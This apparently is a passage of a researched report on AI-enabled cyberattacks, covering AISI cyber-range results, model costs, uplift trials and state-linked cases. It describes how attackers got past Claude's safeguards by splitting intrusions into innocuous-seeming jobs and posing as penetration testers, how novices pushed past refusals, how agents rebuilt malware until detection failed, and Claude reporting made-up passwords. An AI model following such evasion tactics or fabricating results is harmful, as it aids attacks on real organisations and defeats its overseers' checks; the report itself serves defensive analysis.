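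The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 is weak evidence either way, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and OpenAI can close the accounts of people who misuse it. The sceptics have a better argument from later evidence. Martin reports that as late as November 2026, after months in which the number of flaws found had soared, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Defenders may have fixed the flaws first, attackers may have been slow, or a lack of flaws may never have been what held attackers back.

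### What else holds attackers back

Saxe's point that most attackers are not waiting for new exploits leads to the more general claim that an operation's growth is limited by the stage with the least capacity. The gang described by Murray and colleagues breaks into 20 firms a year and gets a ransom from six of them, or 30%. Suppose its staff can negotiate with 60 victims a year and its contacts can launder 40 payments. If AI multiplies its break-ins by ten, it will have 200 victims but can still negotiate with only 60. At the same 30% rate, it will collect 18 ransoms instead of 60.

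That result fully supports neither side. The gang's income triples rather than growing tenfold. Other limits can cap the gain from cheaper break-ins without eliminating it, and the size of the gain depends on how much spare capacity the gang had at the later stages.

Negotiation looks like one of the weaker limits. It takes patience and some knowledge of the victim's finances, but a gang can hire people who know nothing about hacking to do it, and much of the work is writing messages, which language models do well. If AI did all the negotiating in the example, 60 victims would be willing to pay, but the gang could launder the payments of only 40, so laundering would become the limit.

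AI can't help criminals extract money that a victim doesn't have. According to HSToday, the NCSC found that criminals choose victims who are likely to pay, who can't tolerate downtime or who hold sensitive data. A tiny firm with backups and no sensitive data meets none of these conditions, however easy it is to attack.

Laundering is harder to automate. Someone has to turn cryptocurrency into spendable money through exchanges and accounts that police or sanctions officials may be watching. A model can help forge documents or plan transfers, but it cannot make an exchange trustworthy or stop a partner from stealing the proceeds. Since Herley wrote about money mules, however, ransomware gangs have managed to launder large sums, so this limit is more likely to slow the growth of extortion than to prevent it.

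Spies have a different problem, which is knowing what to take. An intruder in a ministry's network may have access to millions of documents, most of them dull, and copying everything risks detection. The sceptics' case is weak here. The NCSC thought in 2024 that AI was highly likely to help attackers pick out high-value material, and in 2025 it was almost certain that attackers were already using AI to process stolen data. The Enron experiment by Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can search other people's email well. But AI can't make a government want the information or act on it.

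The need to stay hidden limits spies more than ransomware gangs, since a gang announces itself once it has locked the files. Running more operations also creates more chances to be caught. If an agency uses the same malware everywhere, and each operation carries a 2% chance that someone discovers it, the chance of discovery is 18% over ten operations and 64% over 50. One discovery can then expose all the agency's other operations, because defenders know what to look for.

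AI can loosen this limit by reducing the work of writing different malware for each target. The NCSC thought it highly likely that by 2027 skilled attackers would be using automation to evade detection, and expected them to experiment with rapid changes to their malware and infrastructure. The gain depends on the operations being separate, because 50 copies of one model may make the same mistakes in 50 networks.

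The last limit is political purpose. In a 2019 essay, *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, the political scientist Joshua Rovner argued that states' activity in cyberspace is largely a contest for information, more like spying than war. On that view, a state that can hack more will mostly learn more. In a 2021 article, *The Subversive Trilemma*, Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers trying to damage or weaken an opponent must trade off speed, intensity of effect and control, because they are secretly manipulating systems that somebody else designed and runs. A rushed operation is more likely to fail or to have unintended effects. AI that studied an unfamiliar power station quickly would ease the trade-off, but the attackers still could not rehearse on the real one.

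In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC partly agrees with Rovner. The agency thinks AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue them. But unchanged goals are reassuring only if they are modest. In December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's energy grid, and the UK and the EU blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. Constantin reports the NCSC's estimate that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked. The attackers were evidently willing to cause a blackout, and those people kept their power because the attack failed.

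China may be the opposite case. Horne said it is highly likely that China intends to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, and that it is the state best placed to do so. A government can intend such attacks for a future war and hold back in peacetime. Greater ability would then add little visible harm for years but a great deal in a crisis, so a quiet period would not show that the risk was low.

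The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for attacks on poor victims and for sabotage, where an attacker needs more than access. It is weakest for espionage, because AI helps spies with the later stages as well as the break-in.

### What each view predicts

A rise in the total number of attacks would do little to show which view is right, because everyone who thinks AI makes break-ins cheaper expects one. Better tests would be whether organisations that keep up with basic defences also suffer more break-ins, and whether ransom payments grow as fast as break-ins. Few of the people and agencies involved have made predictions this specific, so most of those below are inferences from their arguments.

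| Point of disagreement | AI ends the shortage of attackers | AI speeds up familiar attacks | Other limits matter more than skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and obscure organisations | They make up a growing share of the victims of hands-on break-ins | Break-ins rise wherever security is poor, whatever the victim's size | Little change for those that cannot pay much |
| Organisations that keep up with the basics | Clearly more break-ins | Few extra break-ins | Few extra break-ins |
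| Ways in | More unknown flaws, and more flaws in obscure products | The same few routes, used sooner after a flaw becomes public | The same few routes |
| Ransom income | Grows roughly in step with break-ins | No distinct prediction | Grows much more slowly than break-ins |
| State-linked groups | More operations at once, against both harder and less important targets | The same goals, pursued faster and on a larger scale | More stolen data, but little more successful sabotage |
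| The months after a much better model becomes widely available | Harm rises broadly | Harm rises mainly where updates are slow | No clear rise in harm |

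## What tests show AI can do in an intrusion, and at what price

AI was unlikely to put many small firms in danger from ransomware gangs until it could do the hands-on work inside a network. Researchers test whether a model can do this work on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it has to carry out a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has built several ranges, and by late 2026 AI models had solved the hardest of them.

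### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The range AISI has used most in public is called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from scouting to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours, although an earlier paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put it at 14. The designers planted the flaws, so there is always a way through. A second range, Cooling Tower, tests a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs machinery in a factory or power station.

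Each model gets a budget of tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which costs the operator more money but requires no more skill, improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no sign of progress levelling off.

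The best run in those tests completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps represented only about six of the estimated 14 hours of expert work. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the test network The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, as many as the best earlier run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Within a few months, The Last Ones had gone from unsolved to too easy to distinguish well between the best models.

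### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also gives models a set of separate exercises, such as breaking into a website or taking a program apart to find its flaws. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures each exercise by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and used expert estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

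If the horizon doubles every D months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

**2^(t/D)**

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, D, at eight months, which means the tasks AI can complete get 2.8 times longer each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9 times longer each year. Results for general software work from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

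Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview came about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time.

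AISI cannot say how large the jump was, since its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. It also had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the largest budget on the ranges, because without that limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The estimates before Mythos are more robust than the small number of models would suggest, since leaving out any single model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But six long tasks are still weak evidence of what a model can do over a whole working day.

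### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. The range represents an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and nobody deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

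*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped to review. The simulated company's corporate, management and research systems are administered separately, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and each machine runs software that blocks suspicious activity. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research systems. AISI told them only this goal.

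| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months spent building the test. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares passing a test with writing one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

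The two models' methods for getting in are more informative than their speed. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges. The models found routes that the designers did not know about, which suggests that AI can do more than exploit old weaknesses faster.

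Some of the test conditions helped the models, however. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that they in effect began as an attacker with a foothold. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because the set did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked the security updates issued since September, and the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version.

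The models also had no internet access or human help, which made the test harder. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance could each improve the results. AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to place both models in its "Critical" category for cyber capability, which includes the ability to attack well-protected targets in new ways when given only a general goal.

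KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet its security standards. But the agency warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

### What an attempt costs

In mid-2026 AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If an expert needs 20 hours to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, they would have to charge $4.25 an hour to match that price. This comparison makes the models look too cheap, because neither finished the range. The best run in the early tests did about six hours' worth of expert work, which comes to about $14 an hour if the run cost $85. Much of that work would have been useless to an attacker, since an intrusion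 that stops two-thirds of the way through usually earns nothing.

Zero Energy gives a better estimate of the price, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. The ransomware gang that Murray and colleagues describe makes about 200 attempts a year and spends roughly five person-days on each. At $168 an attempt, 200 attempts would cost $33,600 in model fees, a third of one average ransom. That is about $34 for each of the gang's person-days, but the model could not do all of that work. The five days include choosing victims and getting in, and none of AISI's figures include staying hidden or collecting the money.

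Prices have also fallen quickly. In AISI's tests on the Zero Energy range, the median cost of a solve was 61% lower with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, fees are unlikely to deter anyone who expects a ransom in the tens of thousands of dollars. The worked example assumed a small firm that would pay $40,000 and an AI-assisted attempt that cost $280. A $168 fee would leave $112 for everything else, so the example is plausible only if people spend very little time on each victim.

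How much time people still have to spend varies with the method. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers turned several models on a test copy of their own research platform, which runs on rented cloud servers. They tried three methods:

- a model read the source code and reported problems
- an agent worked by itself on the running system, starting with an ordinary researcher's access
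- a security researcher directed a model and approved each action

Reading the code took the least effort to set up but the most human time overall, because experienced engineers had to sort serious reports from false or trivial ones. The other two methods both found a flaw in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could exploit it in five steps to access other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150, and model use for the whole two-week project cost less than £1,000.

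An attacker would want methods that act on the running system, because the model can then check for itself whether a step has worked. But defenders may notice the step too.

### What happens when somebody is watching

The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model can guess passwords without trying to avoid detection. Zero Energy added automatic protection on each machine, but no security team, human or AI, investigated what the models were doing. Thesis9 reports that AISI concluded the test cannot show whether a model would escape detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

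The time a model takes also matters if somebody is monitoring for attacks. In GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, a security team would have had 15 hours to notice the attack, investigate and cut off access. In the fastest run it would have had about five, which can easily fall within one night. The NCSC expects attacks like these to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody is available to respond. This gives a large company an advantage over the 50-person software firm in Irregular's example, even if both have installed the same updates.

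AISI's test on its own platform used the same monitoring as the live system, so it gives some direct evidence about detection. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced product detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take over other identities and unexpected network traffic. This suggests that an alerting product alone is weak protection. However, nobody removed the agent when the alerts appeared, so the test does not show how far it would have got against a team that responded.

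Newer ranges include more defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges that covers both breaking into web applications and moving through a company's network, includes protective software on the machines. Some of the AI systems altered their malicious code until it got past that software. They completed a meaningful share of the attack tasks and also found flaws the designers had not included in the benchmark. Defensive software is still easier to simulate than a security team, which can change its plans once it detects an intruder.

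AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. In the next version of Zero Energy, it will also test models starting from outside the network and from an existing foothold inside it. This should show whether a model that moves well through a network can also get into one without help. Until then, we can learn more from the ranges about ransomware gangs than about spies, who have to stay hidden for much longer.

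### How long before anybody can download it

OpenAI restricts its public models, so criminals cannot simply buy the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested, but they can download open-weight models. AISI produced the best known estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on hacking by comparing each open model with the older closed models that performed about as well.

On AISI's separate exercises, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which came out seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI is less confident in the range comparison because it has few ranges and because a model that stalls on one may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of a long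 task.

Open models were also much cheaper. A full-length range run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, though V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. On exercises that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with many simple tasks can therefore use the cheap model and pay for a better one only when the cheap one fails.

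The next leading open model had to be measured against Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had moved the frontier a long way. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

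| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Runs that finished The Last Ones | None reported | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control | None reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The last row counts the flaws through which a model could run any code, which is what an attacker usually wants.

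The lag varies by test. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage of exploit writing, which the best closed models reached on about half the flaws. The gap in exploit writing would matter more to a spy agency that needs a new way into a browser than to a gang that gets in with stolen passwords. The gang can use a model that completes an attack on a weakly defended network one time in ten, provided failures are cheap.

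Safeguards on closed models keep an ability away from criminals only until open models catch up, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its trained refusals. In practice, testers had little need to do this. When V4-Pro occasionally refused an exercise, AISI asked again, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking the range.

If the lag of four to seven months holds, open models will match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. The NCSC thinks open models will likely have comparable ability at some point in 2027. AISI warns that the past lag does not show whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps, and Kimi K3's failure at the last stage of exploit writing is a reason to take the warning seriously. Criminals may also get closed models' abilities sooner through illegal resellers of access, which the NCSC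 says attackers use as well as open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

A few months' delay still helps, because defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before the open model arrives. The benefit goes mainly to organisations that install the fixes. If nobody updates a printer, a six-month delay only postpones the risk to it.

### What happened when people used the models

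A range score describes how a model performs alone, when set up by researchers who know how to do it. Early attackers mostly used AI as an assistant, so AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much it helped people. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds. Only half of the participants could use AI models. Each participant had to work through a chain of tasks that involved attacking networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

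AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences could also be due to chance.

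The lack of a statistically significant difference here does not show that AI had no effect. Suppose half the participants were novices, so that about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. With groups of that size, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates can be about 22 points either way. An 18-point gain would then be compatible with no true effect, but also with an alarming 40-point one. The trial provides better evidence against a large gain on the hard chains, where almost everyone failed.

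The novices gained most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them enough basic knowledge or encouragement to keep going, but helped them less with later tasks. This fits Schneier's concern about people who want to cause trouble but never had the patience to learn. If AI mainly gets beginners started, it may increase the number of people who try more than the number who succeed.

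Safeguards slowed participants down but didn't stop them. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those refused needed three or more further messages. A smaller experiment, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, found that models rarely refused requests for an attack made one step at a time, even though the same models identified the attack as dangerous when asked about it separately. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average.

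Contest results suggest that novices may not benefit most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. The competition compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, and less-skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

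Differences in task difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. Experts already succeed at easy tasks, so only novices have room to improve. On hard tasks, an assistant that gets a person part of the way helps only those who can do the rest. Neither pattern holds once the model can finish the task without a person.

### Why the trial and the ranges disagree

RAND's own researchers soon showed how much that condition mattered. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. They used simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agents solved every challenge, each in less than an hour; people in the trial had been given eight hours. The total cost for all the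 challenges was less than $20.

| Test | When | Who did the work | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's trial | September 2025 to January 2026 | People, half of them with a chatbot | OpenAI o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| RAND's re-test | Spring 2026 | Agents, with light supervision | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| The Last Ones, first full solves | April 2026 | Agents alone | Mythos Preview |
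| Zero Energy | Late 2026 | Agents alone | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol |

The re-test used newer models than the trial, and those models could run commands themselves. Nobody has separated the effects of these two changes. A novice with a chatbot has to describe the problem, copy a command, run it, and recognise which part of the result matters. A mistake at any step can leave the model with bad information or none. An agent reads the results directly and can try hundreds of commands, where a novice might get tired or discouraged.

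The trial therefore reflects conditions in 2025, when attackers had to be able to follow a model's advice, and is poor evidence of what a novice with an agent can do now. But the re-test may make hacking look slightly easier than it is, because it used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to find hidden text in a vulnerable system that nobody defends. In one case, a model also saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a danger in itself, since an agent could exploit a real system whose owners had not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack.

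Neither test measures how much more an experienced team can do with agents, which may matter most for APTs. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure this on Zero Energy either. A skilled person could stop an agent from pursuing a hopeless idea, or tell it which alarms to avoid, so a range score may understate what such a team could achieve. The same score overstates what somebody who cannot set up an agent properly could achieve. Both are reasons to be cautious about using range scores directly in estimates of harm.

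### Which stages AI makes cheaper

A total score also doesn't show which parts of an attack have become cheaper. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out by studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat-intelligence staff had recorded from more than 20 countries. People had asked for help with researching published flaws, writing more convincing emails, fixing malicious scripts and picking out sensitive documents from large collections. The records don't show whether using AI for these tasks worked.

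The researchers used this and other incident data to choose seven common patterns of attack, then looked for the bottlenecks in each. They judged each stage by the time, effort and knowledge it required, and by how hard it was to repeat against many targets. They then worked with outside organisations to write 50 challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. The challenges were new so that a model could not have seen the answers in its training data.

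They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50. It solved six of the eight easy challenges, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. By type of skill, it solved:

- 40% of challenges on hiding an operation
- 30% on writing malware
- 11% on gathering information
- 6% on exploiting flaws

The model did best at hiding because those challenges rarely needed a long series of exact commands. In other challenges, it often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of a plan that had already failed. Each attempt was also limited to 30 commands, a much tighter limit than on AISI's later ranges. The researchers concluded that AI at the time let attackers work faster and at larger scale, but could not run a whole attack or help much with a serious one.

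That conclusion is now out of date, and the order of the stages seems to have changed too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success both on challenges that simulate network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evading detection was the weakest skill in these tests and hardly improved, with 52% success compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular's challenges differ from the other company's, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

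The Google DeepMind results suggest that hiding is hard partly because it depends on knowing how the defenders detect intruders. The model found a hidden file unnoticed in 50% of attempts when it knew how the detection method worked, but in only 5% when it didn't. Against a real security product, it succeeded in 10% of attempts with or without that knowledge. An attacker who can study a copy of the victim's defences may do much better than one who has to guess, and APTs have more time and money for that preparation than a gang choosing among hundreds of small firms.

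Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, although it solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Both results can be true because Zero Energy had some protections switched off and gave the models an unintended head start. Together, they indicate that the model can break into an ordinary, unmonitored company network but not the best-protected systems. Most of the organisations that skilled attackers once left alone have defences well within the model's ability to breach.

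## What state-linked groups have done with AI

Tests on simulated networks show what a model can do, but not how state-linked groups use it. Almost everything the public knows about their use of AI comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which a company or agency describes attacks it has observed or stopped. The publishers choose which cases to include and usually withhold much of the evidence.

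### How investigators learn what happened

The maker of a closed model can read the instructions that attackers gave it and the commands it ran for them. Automatic filters flag suspicious accounts, and analysts then look for links between those accounts and known hacking groups. But the maker can't see how attackers used other models, and it sees only part of what happened on the victim's network.

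Firms that investigate break-ins have the malware and the victim's records, but they must infer whether the attackers used AI. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), analysts concluded with high confidence that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit, based on the style of the code. It was full of textbook-like explanations and included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. An attacker could delete such clues in minutes, so this method will often miss AI use by careful groups.

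The published cases are also unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel the company had found. They are good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible, but not of how common it is.

The publishers have commercial interests too. After describing its best-known case, Anthropic argued that defenders need Claude, and Google used its May 2026 report to describe its AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate cases, because an alarming case makes a company's model look powerful but also makes the company look careless.

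Attribution, the judgement about who is behind an attack, is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Companies often withhold their evidence so that attackers can't learn from it. Even good evidence may leave the connection to a government unclear. Hackers who speak Chinese and steal what China wants might work for an intelligence service, sell to one, or hope that one will hire them.

### 832 banned accounts

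A study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 gives some idea of what is typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched each account's activity to the ATT&CK catalogue and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

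Most users wanted help with preparation. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used AI to write malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. From the first half of the year to the second, use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

That last increase is less dramatic than it looks, because the score measures how worrying the misuse was, and a failed plan can still score highly. It also gives extra weight to work inside a victim's network, so any shift towards such work raises scores. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

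The study covers attackers of every kind, and one group can hold many accounts, so it can't show how common AI use is among APTs. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that skilled attackers may avoid a service that monitors them and use open-weight models or another supplier instead. Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable groups do.

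### How much work a major operation used to take

A major APT operation, such as one against a government department, takes 10,000 hours of labour or more, according to a rough 2023 estimate based partly on the SolarWinds operation. Technology executives told a US Senate hearing that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on SolarWinds, but they had a reason to exaggerate because the hackers had broken into some of their companies. If only 200 people worked 40-hour weeks for eight weeks, the total would be 64,000 hours. Large groups also run 1,000 or more servers around the world to hide where their attacks come from, and setting those up might take 10,000 hours by itself.

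These inputs are guesses, so the estimate is useful mainly as a lower limit. At 1,800 hours a year, 10,000 hours is about five and a half years of one person's work. RAND's OC4 operations, which take 100 people working for a year, would need 180,000 hours. A team of ten could do 10,000 hours in six or seven months, which is closer to RAND's description of OC3.

### GTG-1002: about 30 targets at once

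In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state.

The group built software that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a system or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. The software kept a record of progress, so an attack could continue for days without anyone having to reconstruct the earlier steps.

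Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it took. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic gave two examples of how the time was divided:

| Job | Claude's time | Operators' time | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw and use it to get in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved the exploit |
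| Take data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved what to take |

In these examples, people supplied about 3% to 5% of the working time. Their share of the whole campaign was higher, at 10% to 20%, probably because they did most of the setup.

Despite this level of automation, Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. The victims included major technology companies and government agencies, and there were signs that the operators passed lasting access on to other teams. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

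### Objections to Anthropic's account

Manheim called Anthropic's account exaggerated, but outsiders had little way to check. Anthropic named no victims and gave no evidence for blaming China. It also published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could have searched for in their own records.

The company did notify the affected organisations and the authorities, and its September 2026 report included such traces for several later cases. Other companies have since described similar methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a suspected China-linked group using two agentic offensive frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google's finding makes Anthropic's description of the method more credible, though it doesn't confirm the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic inferred the high degree of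 automation partly from the speed of the requests, which reached several operations per second. That speed is good evidence that nobody was typing each command, but weaker evidence for the exact share of the work that was automated.

GTG-1002 used no new techniques and relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in its attack, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used. They still gave it the maximum risk score because AI connected the stages of the attack and decided what to do next. The tools were already available to everyone, but without AI, using them on 30 organisations at once would have taken many more skilled people.

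The low success rate matters more for spies than it would for criminals. If "a handful" means five, the group breached about one target in six, which would be a good result for attempts that took little effort. But the volume of activity eventually exposed the group. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and warned the organisations it had attacked, so it may have lost some of the access it had gained.

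Manheim was right that this case provides little evidence about unsophisticated attackers, since Anthropic described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professional. His objection is harder to apply to later cases.

### GTG-20006: rebuilding malware after each detection

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for an espionage group that it ties to Russia. The attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, the hackers whom the US and British governments blame for the SolarWinds breach. A group with that history didn't need AI to break into important networks, so the case helps show what AI adds for already skilled hackers.

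Once a defender finds a copy of custom malware, security vendors update their products to recognise it, and the attackers have to write something new. GTG-20006 gave this work to AI agents, which checked whether security products could detect the group's malware. If a product detected it, the agents found the part responsible, changed it, rebuilt the program and tested it again. They repeated this until the products no longer detected the malware, then made it ready for use.

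Private testing helps explain how a model can be useful for evasion without being good at it, since a failed attempt wastes only some computing time. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about half of the challenges that involved evading detection. If each rebuilt version independently had a 50% chance of getting past a product, five versions would give the attackers a 97% chance that at least one got through.

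Anthropic concluded that capable attackers can now "at least in theory" get around detections faster than defenders can produce them. This advantage applies mainly against products that recognise particular files or pieces of code. Malware with altered code still has to collect data and send it out, and defenders can look for that behaviour.

AI also did much of the other work. It researched and registered web addresses for phishing, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. It ran commands on victims' machines, moved through networks under the operators' direction, and extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In the phishing operation, people stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions the agents followed.

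The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its gains were substantial:

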